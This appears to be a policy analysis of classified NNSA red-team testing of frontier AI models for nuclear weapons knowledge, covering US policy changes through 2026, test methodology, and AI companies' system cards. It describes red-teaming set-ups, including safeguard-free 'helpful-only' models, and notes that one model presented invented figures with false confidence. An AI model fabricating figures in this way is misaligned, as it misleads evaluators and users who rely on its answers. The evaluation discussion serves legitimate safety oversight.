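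All three of the memorandum's deadlines fell after Biden left office on 20 January 2025. President Trump revoked the 2023 order the same day. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) recounts that he soon issued another order telling officials to end his predecessor's measures to regulate advanced AI. In November 2024, Axios had reasonably questioned whether the safety-testing partnerships would survive the transition.

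The nuclear work survived. Trump left the memorandum in place for more than sixteen months, so it outlasted the order it was based on. DOE's description of its role also hardly changed. In October 2024, the department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* listed leading the government's nuclear and radiological tests of frontier models among the tasks Biden had given the department. DOE's AI page from June 2025, under Trump, uses almost the same words: "DOE leads, via NNSA, the safety testing and systematic evaluations of frontier AI models".

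DOE also says on the page that it coordinates assessments of chemical, biological and other threats across the government. The page does not mention the revoked order or give the number of models NNSA had tested. It shows that DOE still claimed the job several months into the new administration. It does not show whether NNSA met the memorandum's deadlines, and DOE does not appear to have said so publicly either way.

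Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also kept the idea of testing. It recommended that CAISI, as the Commerce centre was by then called, lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, working with developers and other agencies that had relevant expertise. The plan named nuclear weapons among the dangers. It made only recommendations and put no new duty on companies to submit their models.

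A month later Anthropic announced the classifier it had built with NNSA. In a later statement on the Genesis Mission, DOE's programme to use AI in scientific research, Anthropic cited the classifier and the introduction of Claude at Livermore as parts of a multi-year partnership that it hoped to expand. At that point, testing AI models for nuclear weapons knowledge seemed to have become one of the few AI safety policies with support from both parties.

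### The order of 27 February 2026

The break came from a dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic did not want the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded access for every lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026, about an hour before Hegseth's deadline for the company to give in, Trump announced on social media that he was directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology" (WYSU, *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*, 2026). He allowed agencies six months to phase it out, which would have run to late August. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety dispute* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) describes the announcement as the climax of an unusually public clash over AI safeguards.

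The quarrel did involve nuclear weapons. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that the two sides had argued over a hypothetical nuclear attack and whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an incoming missile. That argument was about who controls a military tool, and nobody in these accounts complained that Claude revealed weapons secrets or that NNSA's tests had gone badly.

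The order affected DOE immediately. According to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026), Claude was available throughout Livermore, which employs nearly 10,000 people, and was also used at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that DOE was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology", as the president had directed. The spokesperson did not say what would happen to the red teaming.

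It is unclear whether the order applied to the testing. NNSA staff run Claude when they test it, which is use of Anthropic's technology in the ordinary sense, but their purpose is to examine a product that other people use. Trump did not distinguish between this and other kinds of use in his announcement.

Hegseth created a second obstacle by declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk". He said that no contractor, supplier or partner doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with the company. Private contractors run the weapons laboratories, and some of the firms behind them also work for the military. If officials applied his words literally, the laboratories' operators might have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon, even if DOE wanted the testing to continue.

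Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by 9 March the White House was preparing a formal executive order to remove Anthropic's products from the government. The Treasury had already begun to drop them, and Anthropic was suing the Pentagon over the supply-chain label, which affected its standing as a supplier. Even a complete victory would have lifted the ban on working with the company without, by itself, obliging NNSA to resume a voluntary test.

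The public record does not establish whether NNSA kept testing Claude after February. Anthropic's revised system card for Opus 4.6, issued on 6 March, a week after the order, still described the partnership as current. This is weak evidence that testing continued, because the revision corrected some benchmark scores and the company may have left the rest alone. The February card had a short section on nuclear and radiological risk, but the contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, has headings for chemical and biological evaluations and none for nuclear ones. That might reflect the end of testing, but this evidence is also weak because the company had reorganised its risk categories.

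The episode showed that voluntary testing has a weakness however good the tests are, because either side can end it. The public can keep using a company's model after the government stops, so an order that also ended the nuclear testing would remove the check without reducing the risk. The company could also withdraw its models from testing over a contract dispute or because it disliked the government's conditions.

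There is a fair argument for starting with a voluntary approach. Developers might share less about their models with an agency that could punish them, and the 2024 pilot began without waiting for Congress. This argument is less persuasive as a reason to leave a permanent task without protection, particularly when the developer has no comparable tests of its own.

### The position in December 2026

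In early June 2026 Trump issued the *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum and the guidance that agencies had issued under it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the old memorandum outdated and said it had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". It did not single out the testing of AI models for nuclear knowledge for criticism.

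The public text of the new memorandum contains no instruction to test frontier models for nuclear or radiological risk. The Secretary of Energy's tasks include helping to plan secure computing facilities, applying AI to national security through the Genesis Mission, and helping to form partnerships with willing companies. Those partnerships may include joint red teaming, but their aim is to protect American AI from theft and copying. The memorandum's provisions on testing mostly concern whether AI systems that the government itself uses are reliable and secure.

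Biden's 30-day target for evaluations and his requirement for a yearly report on nuclear risk therefore no longer have a public basis. DOE owed at most one of those reports, because the first was due in July 2025 and Trump rescinded the memorandum shortly before the second was due.

The testing may still be authorized. Trump ordered a classified annex on sensitive matters within 90 days, and it could secretly assign the same work to NNSA. The new memorandum also leaves intact the powers that agencies hold by law. NNSA was testing Claude before Biden's memorandum existed, so it can presumably do so after its repeal. The repeal did remove, at least in public, the instruction to test on a schedule and report the results to the president.

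In one clause, Trump told defence and intelligence chiefs, and the heads of other agencies responsible for national security systems, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to stop the government from using an AI system that its forces depend on. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons that include "test and evaluation arrangements". An agency could therefore keep testing a model it is no longer allowed to buy, if its head approves an exception and reports it to the White House in writing. The clause does not name Anthropic, and nothing public shows that DOE has used the clause to test models for nuclear weapons knowledge.

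NNSA has continued to treat AI as part of its job in at least one funding request. In *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*, a proposal to the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for replacing old computer systems, the agency cites AI technologies that "could compromise nuclear security" among the reasons it needs better infrastructure.

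Klare sees the new memorandum and an executive order issued a few days earlier, on 2 June, as signs of a more cautious administration. But the order's testing provisions concern classified benchmarks for cyber capabilities, so they do not fill the gap for nuclear risk. In September the White House signed an accord with leading AI companies, also voluntary. It is unclear whether the accord gives DOE any part in testing, but because it is voluntary, it cannot oblige a company to send a model to NNSA.

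## How a classified test is run

NNSA has not published a protocol for its tests. Outsiders know about them only from a few paragraphs by Anthropic, some reporting by Axios and the general rules on classified information. These sources are enough to put the steps in order. NNSA gets the model running on a secure system, cleared staff question it, someone judges the answers, officials cut the findings down to what the company may receive, and the process repeats with a newer model. The evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

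### Bringing the model to the secrets

NNSA's testers cannot send questions to Claude over the internet to commercial servers, as members of the public do, because a weapon expert's question can itself give away a secret. It may contain a classified number or show which problem the expert considers hard. If the expert asks follow-up questions about one of the model's suggestions and ignores another, anyone who reads the log can guess which one was promising. A few hundred questions that are harmless individually could also be secret when compiled.

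The model's answers create a similar problem. Zhang and Henderson cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. If a model produced a design as good on a commercial server, people without clearances would have a document that the government might treat the same way.

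The model therefore has to run where the classified information is kept. Claude ran in a Top Secret environment, and Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, to prepare Claude for government use, as Axios reported in 2024. AWS runs a separate cloud for Top Secret work. The tests probably took place there, and probably neither the questions nor the answers went back to Anthropic, since the arrangement is meant to keep them inside.

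Anthropic has not said how it protects the model's weights on a system that most of its staff cannot access, or whether the copy NNSA received was identical to the public version. It is also unclear whether any of the company's employees are cleared to read the conversations.

### Questioning the model and judging the answers

NNSA staff red teamed Claude models in the secure environment for a year before the agency and Anthropic began to build safeguards, according to Anthropic's August 2025 account. Neither has disclosed how many people took part, how many questions they asked, or how much of the work scientists at the weapons laboratories did. Nor have they said whether people typed the questions or software sent them automatically. Biden's memorandum had asked for both methods.

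A year is also a poor measure of effort, since a year at NNSA could mean a large team working full time or a few people working occasionally. For biological risks, by contrast, Anthropic discloses that specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte spent three days questioning Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The Commerce Department's testing centre had one week with Claude Opus 4.5, including at least two or three days of red teaming, according to the model's system card.

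How the answers are judged must mostly be inferred. The graders must be cleared experts, and since NNSA gives Anthropic "metrics", someone presumably turns the answers into numbers. The scale and what it measures are unknown. An answer can be accurate but available in any textbook. It can help a weapons programme without containing a secret, or contain Restricted Data that would be useless to anyone without plutonium. The same model could therefore do well on a count of secrets revealed and badly on a measure of uplift, or the reverse.

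### What the company receives

Besides the high-level metrics and guidance, NNSA has given Anthropic a list of risk indicators, written at a classification level that the company's staff may see. Someone with authority over classification presumably checks this material before it leaves the secure system, since DOE's rules would not let a tester email a summary without review. It is not known how long the check takes, or whether Anthropic gets a verdict on each model or only a general sense of where the problems are.

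In the nuclear tests, NNSA has the complete assessment and the developer sees a summary. In biology tests, the developer knows more than the testers. Anthropic withholds some thresholds and results from the public but writes that it shares its complete assessment with the outside groups that test its models before release.

It is unclear how Anthropic uses that summary when it decides whether to release a model. For Opus 4.5, it used thresholds that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. A model would cross the higher threshold if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 did not cross it, but its published reasoning was about biology. The company wrote that NNSA's results inform its safety measures but did not say whether they counted towards this decision.

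Anthropic has since changed its thresholds. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, has two weapons thresholds, which name only chemical and biological weapons. A separate threshold, for AI that automates research, gives weapons development as an example of a worrying field. Anthropic could still act on a bad nuclear result, but it no longer has a published nuclear threshold.

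### Which models NNSA has tested

Anthropic has named only two models that NNSA tested. NNSA has very probably tested later models, since the work continued after the pilot, but the record does not show which ones.

| Model | Public release | Public record of NNSA testing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | March 2024 | Testing began in April 2024 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Testing under way in November 2024, in a pilot planned to run to February 2025 |
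| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | System card describes the partnership but no test of these models |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Same as for Opus 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Same as for Opus 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | No nuclear heading in the system card's contents list |

The passage on nuclear risk in the Opus 4.5 card is nearly identical to the one in the Opus 4 card. It seems to be a standard description of the partnership, so it is only weak evidence that NNSA had tested either model before that model's release.

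### Choices that decide what a result means

Almost nothing is public about how NNSA sets up its tests, and without that information even a published score would mean little. The industry has not supplied these details either. The Frontier Model Forum plans shared nuclear evaluations, but will release material only after experts have reviewed it for hazards. Anthropic describes its chemical and biological tests in far more detail, and those tests show how much the set-up can matter.

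Testers can run the model with or without its safeguards. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse dangerous requests, and its products can add filters that check conversations. Testing with these safeguards shows what an ordinary user could get, while testing without them shows what the model could do if someone defeated the safeguards or stole the weights. For many biological tests, Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, with the safeguards removed. Anthropic reports that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused, so even these tests can understate a model's ability.

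It is unknown whether NNSA tests the public version of a model or a modified one. Axios described the first tests as a check that Claude wasn't sharing dangerous information, which is consistent with testing the public version. In a later memorandum, Biden told NNSA to test modified models where appropriate. If NNSA tested only the public version of Claude 3 Sonnet, a reassuring result might have meant only that the model refused to answer.

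A model with tools and documents can do more than one that relies on its training alone. Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 search and research tools for questions about biological knowledge, and specialised software for longer tasks. A Top Secret system presumably has no connection to the open internet, so a model there could not search the web, though NNSA could copy documents in or build a substitute. A test without search would tend to understate what a member of the public could achieve with the model, while giving it the laboratories' own files would overstate this. No public account mentions tools in the nuclear tests.

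Some evidence from the Defense Department suggests that classified systems get simpler forms of AI first. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, who describes the military's Claude as closer to a chatbot than to an agent that acts on its own. If the same was true at NNSA, its testers would have learned little about what an agent could do.

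Tests also vary in length, from a single question with a graded answer to days of working with the model on a project. Single questions are a reasonable way to find out whether a model will state a particular secret, but a poor way to find out whether it can help someone through a design problem in which each step depends on the last. Anthropic chose long, multi-step tasks for biology because it thinks the real obstacles lie there. The time allowed also affects scores. In a trial on reconstructing a virus, experts working with Opus 4.5 had four days, while an earlier group using Opus 4 had two. The people working without Claude also did better with the extra time, so Anthropic compared each model only with its own control group. NNSA has not disclosed whether it runs long projects, though its year of red teaming would have allowed time for them.

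The testers also affect the result. Experts can steer a model towards a good answer and notice when it is wrong, while a novice may accept the mistake. Red teamers working with Mythos 5.1 found that users who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Experts also disagree. Two chemists rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third scored it zero. With a panel that small, replacing one person could change the conclusion.

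NNSA's testers are experts almost by definition, so their results probably show what a skilled user could get from a model. To measure what a novice could get, NNSA would need people who have clearances but know little about weapons. Livermore found three such people in the 1960s, but nothing public suggests that NNSA has tried this. Knowing about weapons is also different from being good at using AI. In one of Anthropic's exercises, on protecting a crop from an engineered disease, biologists worked alongside specialists in language models. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from teams that included plant-disease specialists. A warhead designer might get more out of a model by working with someone who uses one every day than by working alone.

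Finally, measuring uplift requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't. Anthropic asked groups of eight to ten people to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with up to two days to do it. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about two and a half times as much. Anthropic sets its baseline at the tools available in 2023, so the comparison group doesn't use search engines with built-in chatbots.

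It is unknown whether NNSA makes such a comparison. It may not need one if the aim is to learn whether a model reveals Restricted Data, because a correct secret is a bad result however easily someone could have found it elsewhere. The comparison matters if the aim is to measure danger, since a model that repeats what a search engine would find in ten minutes adds very little. The few public statements about the tests mention both sensitive information and help with weapons without separating them.

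### Secure computers that can run the models

Since the pilot, the laboratories have gained more places to run commercial AI on classified information. NNSA (2025) announced in August that Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, was running OpenAI's o-series models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Los Alamos had moved the machine to a classified network earlier that year, and researchers at all three weapons laboratories share it. Venado was then the world's 19th-fastest supercomputer.

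NNSA announced this as a research tool. Its examples include studying how plutonium ages, and the agency's acting head spoke of analysing diagnostic data, designing experiments and improving how facilities run. One item on the list, "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats", is close to AI safety. The announcement also mentions earlier AI safety work between Los Alamos and OpenAI, but does not mention testing the models for nuclear weapons knowledge.

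In June 2026 NNSA followed with a cloud service for Secret/Restricted Data, meaning nuclear weapons information at the Secret level (NNSA, 2026). AWS helped set up the service, which connects the agency's laboratories and plants. Its stated uses are engineering, simulation, data analysis and the Genesis Mission. NNSA again did not mention risk testing.

NNSA called this the first cloud to receive "enterprise authorization" for such data, so the system used in the 2024 tests may not have been approved for Restricted Data. Approval to handle Top Secret information does not automatically cover Restricted Data, and without that coverage the testers would have had to avoid the most revealing questions. But "enterprise" probably refers to approval across the whole agency, and the 2024 system could have had a narrower approval for one project. The public record does not show whether it did.

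These systems remove one obstacle to testing, the need for a new installation. If OpenAI's models already run on Venado, a cleared expert could in principle question them there, but would still need permission and a test plan. Scientists who use the models for their own work may also notice if a model outputs something it shouldn't, unprompted, but no public source shows that anyone collects such observations.

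### Testing models before they are out of date

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out about two months after NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet. Releases have continued at nearly the same pace. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and issued system cards for Claude Mythos Preview in April, Claude Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September. A tester would usually have had two or three months to examine each of these models before the next arrived.

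Installation can take up most of that time. A source close to Palantir, the company that hosted Claude on military networks, told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple. But a replacement has to pass strict security reviews before it can be installed on a classified system, and Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". DOE has its own procedures, which may be faster or slower. If approval took three months and testing took one, the results would arrive after the next model was on sale.

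Expert time is probably the other limit. The people best able to grade answers about warheads also have to maintain warheads, and NNSA cannot quickly hire more of them because each needs a clearance and years of experience. Automated tests would help, since experts could write the questions once and reuse them. Biden asked for such tests in his memorandum, but NNSA has not disclosed whether it built them.

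Long delays may be avoidable. Finley (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* that intelligence agencies had worked with Anthropic to look for weaknesses in highly secure government computers. A senator mentioned the exercise at a hearing on 11 June, about two months after the system card for Mythos Preview came out. The agencies were using the model to test their computers rather than testing the model for nuclear knowledge, and Finley's account does not establish that they installed it on a classified network. Still, officials evidently obtained a new model quickly when they wanted it, even during the government's public quarrel with the company.

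President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. A month might be enough to run a prepared set of questions on a system that already had approval, but would be very short for anything like the original pilot, which was due to last about ten months.

If experts find that a model gives dangerous help, the result is still useful when it arrives late, because the model's successor probably will too unless the developer has done something about it. A reassuring result goes out of date much faster. In Anthropic's trials on reconstructing a virus, people using Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 1.32 times as well as those with only the internet. The figure rose to 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, which came out nine months after Sonnet 3.7. If nuclear knowledge improved at anything like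 that rate, a clean result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be weak evidence that the models on sale in 2026 are safe.

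## What only cleared experts can measure, and what companies measure without them

People need a clearance to test an AI model's nuclear knowledge when the question, the correct answer or the grade is secret, regardless of how hard the physics is. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official, told Axios that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation", which is true largely for legal reasons.

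Other parts of the testing involve no secrets, and companies can do them alone. OpenAI did some of this work in 2024.

### Why the testers need clearances

The most obvious obstacle is that uncleared graders have no answer key. DOE presumes that detailed weapon designs are secret, so these graders would have to work out the correct answers themselves. They could not rely on an answer sounding plausible. Anthropic (2026) reported that in chemistry tests, Claude Mythos 5 presented figures with the same confidence whether it had found them in a source, estimated them or invented them. The only way to tell was to derive the figures again. A competent chemist can do that, but deriving a figure for a warhead is weapon design, and the result could be Restricted Data as soon as the grader wrote it down.

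A question can be secret too, even if its answer is in an ordinary engineering handbook. Suppose designers once lost two years to a problem that no outsider has heard of. Anyone who reads a question about it learns that the problem exists and that a new weapons programme should expect it.

A set of test questions may be classified as a compilation even when each question is harmless on its own, because the questions in a good test are carefully selected. A list of published facts that a model should never combine would help a weapons programme decide what to read.

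Sharing grades is a problem because cleared staff may not confirm a secret to someone without a clearance. If a model tells an AI company's employee something about a weapon, the employee doesn't know whether it's true, and an expert who marks the answer correct would confirm it. NNSA therefore can't simply return graded transcripts.

A total score reveals less than individual marks, but it can still help a company work out which answers are right. Suppose the company knows which ten answers an expert graded. If it learns that seven were right, there are 120 possible sets of right answers, but if it learns that all ten were right, it knows that every answer is correct. If two tests differ by a single answer, a change in the score shows whether that answer was right. This helps explain why NNSA gives Anthropic high-level metrics and guidance instead of detailed results.

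### Open and secret tests

Whether a company can run a test depends mostly on whether the question and the answer key are open or secret.

| | Open answer key | Secret answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | Anyone with the expertise can test. Example: a problem from a university course in reactor physics, with the solution in the textbook. | Anyone can ask, but only a cleared expert can grade. Example: a request to judge whether a roughly described device would work. |
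| Secret question | Only a cleared expert can ask, although the answer is in print. Example: a question about a published property of a common material, worded so that it shows why a weapon designer cares. | Only a cleared expert can ask or grade. Example: a prediction that the expert compares with a measurement from a past weapon test. |

The most awkward case for a company is an unclassified question whose correct answer is classified. Staff or any customer can put the question to the model, but the company cannot tell whether the model's answer is right. If it is, the company may be holding Restricted Data without knowing it. Most misuse would probably start with questions like this, since people who have never worked on weapons have no classified questions to ask, though a state with an existing weapons programme might.

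Companies also can't be sure which kind of test they are running. DOE restricts its classification guides to people who need them, so an engineer may write what looks like a textbook question without knowing that part of the answer is secret. The kind of test can also change during a conversation. An expert who starts with basic physics and follows up on interesting replies may, ten turns later, be asking for answers that only a cleared colleague could grade.

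Officials can sometimes make a classified question unclassified by rewriting it. When NNSA and Anthropic built the nuclear classifier together, NNSA gave the company example prompts, which it used to generate hundreds of test cases. The prompts presumably contained no classified information, and they may have been less probing than the questions NNSA asks in classified tests.

Biologists also use secret answer keys, which require no clearance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its published report on the capabilities, tests and safeguards of a model released in September 2026, describes three tests based on unpublished laboratory results. In one, a company that makes measurements for drug discovery supplied data on 411 mutations of a human protein. The model was given about half of the results and had to predict the rest. The owners of the data were free to share it with OpenAI,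 but no such agreement can give an AI company access to Restricted Data, because the law limits who may see it.

### OpenAI's tests of o1

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) reports three nuclear and radiological evaluations of o1, which the company released in December 2024. OpenAI used no classified information or Restricted Data for these evaluations.

One test had 222 multiple-choice questions about nuclear engineering, mostly on subjects that matter for preventing proliferation, such as reactor physics, enrichment and the detection of radioactive material. The released version of o1 outperformed GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general-purpose model, by 20%.

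A harder set had 87 multiple-choice questions that required expert knowledge, extra calculation or connections between fields. Scores rose significantly from GPT-4o to o1-preview, an early version of o1, then levelled off. The released o1 scored 70%. Most topics concerned radiological devices, sabotage or ways of obtaining radioactive material. Only two, enrichment technology and improvised nuclear devices, were about making a nuclear explosive.

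OpenAI reported no human score to compare with o1's 70%, so the result is hard to interpret. It did report human scores for a similar set of biology questions, on which the median expert scored 57% and the experts' most common answers, taken together, scored 80%. If the nuclear questions were equally hard, o1 did better than a typical specialist, but nothing shows that they were. Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote both nuclear sets, so one person's judgement determined what they covered. Some of the harder questions were also meant to test tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people cannot put into words. This is difficult in a multiple-choice format, because whoever writes the question has to put part of the skill into words.

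For the third evaluation, OpenAI recruited nine specialists with experience in industry and government. They learned the company's four risk levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical), passed a 20-question quiz on them, and then tried to get help with a nuclear or radiological weapon from a version of o1 that had not been trained to refuse. They held 42 conversations. Experts at first rated four of these High, but other experts reviewed those four and lowered the ratings. The final ratings were 32 Low and 10 Medium. The released version refused every prompt from the conversations rated Medium or High, and OpenAI gave o1 an overall rating of Low for this risk.

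Free conversation is a better test of weapon-making help than multiple choice because an expert can pursue a promising answer, but it is also where the missing answer key matters most. OpenAI did not disclose whether any of the nine held clearances, and a clearance would have been of limited help. If a cleared specialist had recognised a secret in one of o1's answers, rating the conversation High because the answer was right would have confirmed the secret to a company with no right to know it. A Low rating could therefore mean that the answer was useless, that nobody on the panel could tell it was right, or that someone could tell but was not free to show it. There is no evidence that the last of these happened, but an unclassified panel has no good way of ruling it out.

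OpenAI believed that the released o1 could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon, but added that this assessment was "limited by what we can test". It wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would require collaboration with DOE.

### From three nuclear evaluations to none

Four months later, OpenAI stopped treating nuclear weapons as one of the main risks it measures. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe harms, divides dangerous capabilities into "Tracked Categories", which the company measures for each major release, and "Research Categories", which it is still studying. Nuclear and radiological weapons are in the research group, while biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI are tracked.

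OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not specify which of these criteria nuclear weapons failed to meet. It said that research categories either need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously, or cause no direct harm but could weaken other safeguards. Nuclear weapons cause direct harm, so the most likely reason is that OpenAI could not measure the risk well enough.

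OpenAI defines the nuclear part of the risk as enabling or significantly accelerating the development of a nuclear threat, or access to one, "while remaining undetected". Allison and Herzog raised a similar concern about hidden programmes. If a model had this ability, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government. It also promised to keep studying such threats and to share summaries of its findings where feasible.

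In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected to other parts of the new policy but was content with this change because he considers biological weapons by far the biggest of the four threats.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, explains the company's view more fully. It states that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context" and that someone who wanted a weapon would also face physical barriers, such as the need to obtain fissile material. The framework formally covers nuclear and radiological risk and sorts models into three tiers. But the second tier mentions only biological and chemical threats, and the examples in the third are biological, so it is unclear what nuclear result would move a model up a tier.

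OpenAI says one obstacle to building a bomb is that the necessary information is classified. This is not very reassuring if the worry is that a model could work it out. The argument about physical barriers is stronger, but it is less reassuring for radiological devices, which need no fissile material.

By September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company no longer included nuclear risk in its ratings. It rated the model Critical for cyberattacks, High for biological and chemical weapons, and below High for AI self-improvement. Ten biological evaluations supported the biological and chemical rating, and OpenAI was about to retire two of them. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran additional external tests.

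In its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic still included a short section on nuclear risk and left the testing to NNSA. In its June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic summarised its findings on catastrophic risk under two headings, one for autonomous AI and one for chemical and biological weapons. It also listed new safeguards for Fable 5 that detect topics in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and work on rival AI systems, but none for nuclear topics. Anthropic may have kept its existing nuclear classifier, since the list covered only additions.

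Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July. The contents list of its card has no nuclear heading either, nor does the one in the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

| System card | Chemical and biological risk | Nuclear and radiological risk |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1, December 2024 | Ten evaluations | Three evaluations, rated Low |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Expert red teaming, trials with human teams, automated tests | Not in the summary of findings |
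| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | About 12 pages | No heading in the contents list |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | About 16 pages | No heading in the contents list |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Ten evaluations and outside testing, rated High | No rating |

In the September card, Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1 against its threshold for automated research, which covers weapons development. It judged that the model fell short because AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the pace of Anthropic's own AI research, and the model was not close to replacing the company's scientists and engineers. This is some reassurance, since a model that can't replace an AI researcher probably can't replace a weapons laboratory. But the evidence is about AI research, and a model far below the threshold might still be useful to a small weapons programme.

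Anthropic says its compliance framework for California's AI law describes how it assesses and mitigates radiological and nuclear threats as well as chemical and biological ones. Its 186-page risk report from August 2026 seems to give radiological and nuclear threats less attention. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the report introduces three threat models: misaligned AI, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

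In an earlier round of the crop-disease exercise, with Mythos 5, two of the three pairs without a plant-disease specialist did better than all three pairs that had one. The pairs had 16 hours, and the graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic also asks its experts to score how much a model helps on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights that few people in the world could offer). Biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2. An uncleared panel could use the bottom of such a scale for nuclear weapon design but would struggle at the top, because it might not recognise a rare insight.

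OpenAI says it emphasizes biology because biological threats are severe. That is a good reason to test biology first, particularly since nothing in biology is as hard to obtain as plutonium, but a poor reason to publish no nuclear rating. OpenAI's own statements suggest that the difficulty of measuring nuclear risk is also a factor. If so, secrecy affects which risks a company reports on, and a short or missing nuclear section does not necessarily mean the company found little danger.

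### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, doubts that cleared testers solve the problem. She argues that probing a model proves nothing if its developer never trained it on sensitive nuclear data. NNSA might find no secrets simply because the model had none, so the result would not show that NNSA had asked the right questions.

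There is a sound statistical point here. Let *c* be the chance, before the test, that a model can give dangerous help, and *s* the chance that the test would detect this ability if it existed. After a clean result, the chance that the model is dangerous is

*c*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *cs*)

With *c* at 20%, a clean result from a test that catches 90% of dangerous models lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 2%. A test that catches only 20% of them lowers it to about 17%, which hardly justifies running the test. Someone who learns only that the result was clean can't tell which kind of test it was. If *c* is 1%, officials learn little from even the better test.

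Her objection therefore weakens as *c* rises from zero. The usual reply is that *c* isn't close to zero, because a model can infer facts it was never given and combine facts that nobody had combined before. Livermore's young physicists did something similar with published sources in the 1960s. For AI, some of the best evidence comes from biology. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a set of unpublished RNA sequences, each with an experimental score, and asked it to predict the scores of others. It beat the 90th percentile of human participants, who were drawn from the top of the US labour market for this work. The answers were also unpublished, so it can't have memorised them.

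That example also shows the limits of the reply. Mythos 5 had experimental data to learn from, while a chatbot user has no results from past weapon tests to give it. The biology and chemistry testers also found Mythos 5 weak at generating new ideas. A capable person or model might reproduce some nuclear secrets by calculating from known physics. But other secrets are measurements from experiments that only a weapons laboratory has done, and reasoning can't replace those, though a good estimate might sometimes be enough. The proportion of secrets of each kind is also secret.

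Khlaaf's premise is also hard to check. Anthropic trains its models on a mixture of public internet text, public and private datasets, and text written by other models. Leaked information stays classified, and officials will not say which web pages contain it, so a company has no reliable way to keep it out of the training data. Even a developer that never set out to train on nuclear secrets cannot rule out that its model was trained on some.

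Her standard may also be too strict for measuring uplift, since a model can help a weapons programme without revealing a secret. It might find errors in a calculation or write simulation software, and a test for such help could detect it even if the model contained no secrets.

None of these replies resolves her point about the quality of the questions. Laboratory scientists deal with the same problem by running a positive control, a sample that should give a positive result if the test works. NNSA could do this inside its secure systems by giving a model documents that contain relevant secrets and checking whether testers who did not know about the documents detected the difference. If they missed it, a clean result for an ordinary model would mean little. Nothing public shows that the agency has tried this.

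### What a negative result does support

A negative result is evidence about one version of a model, questioned by specific people in a specific way, and the number of attempts limits what it can rule out. None of the 42 conversations with o1 kept a High rating, but even if they were a random sample of what such experts would try, the true rate of High conversations could be as high as about 7% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Only nine people held the conversations, and they may have shared the same blind spots.

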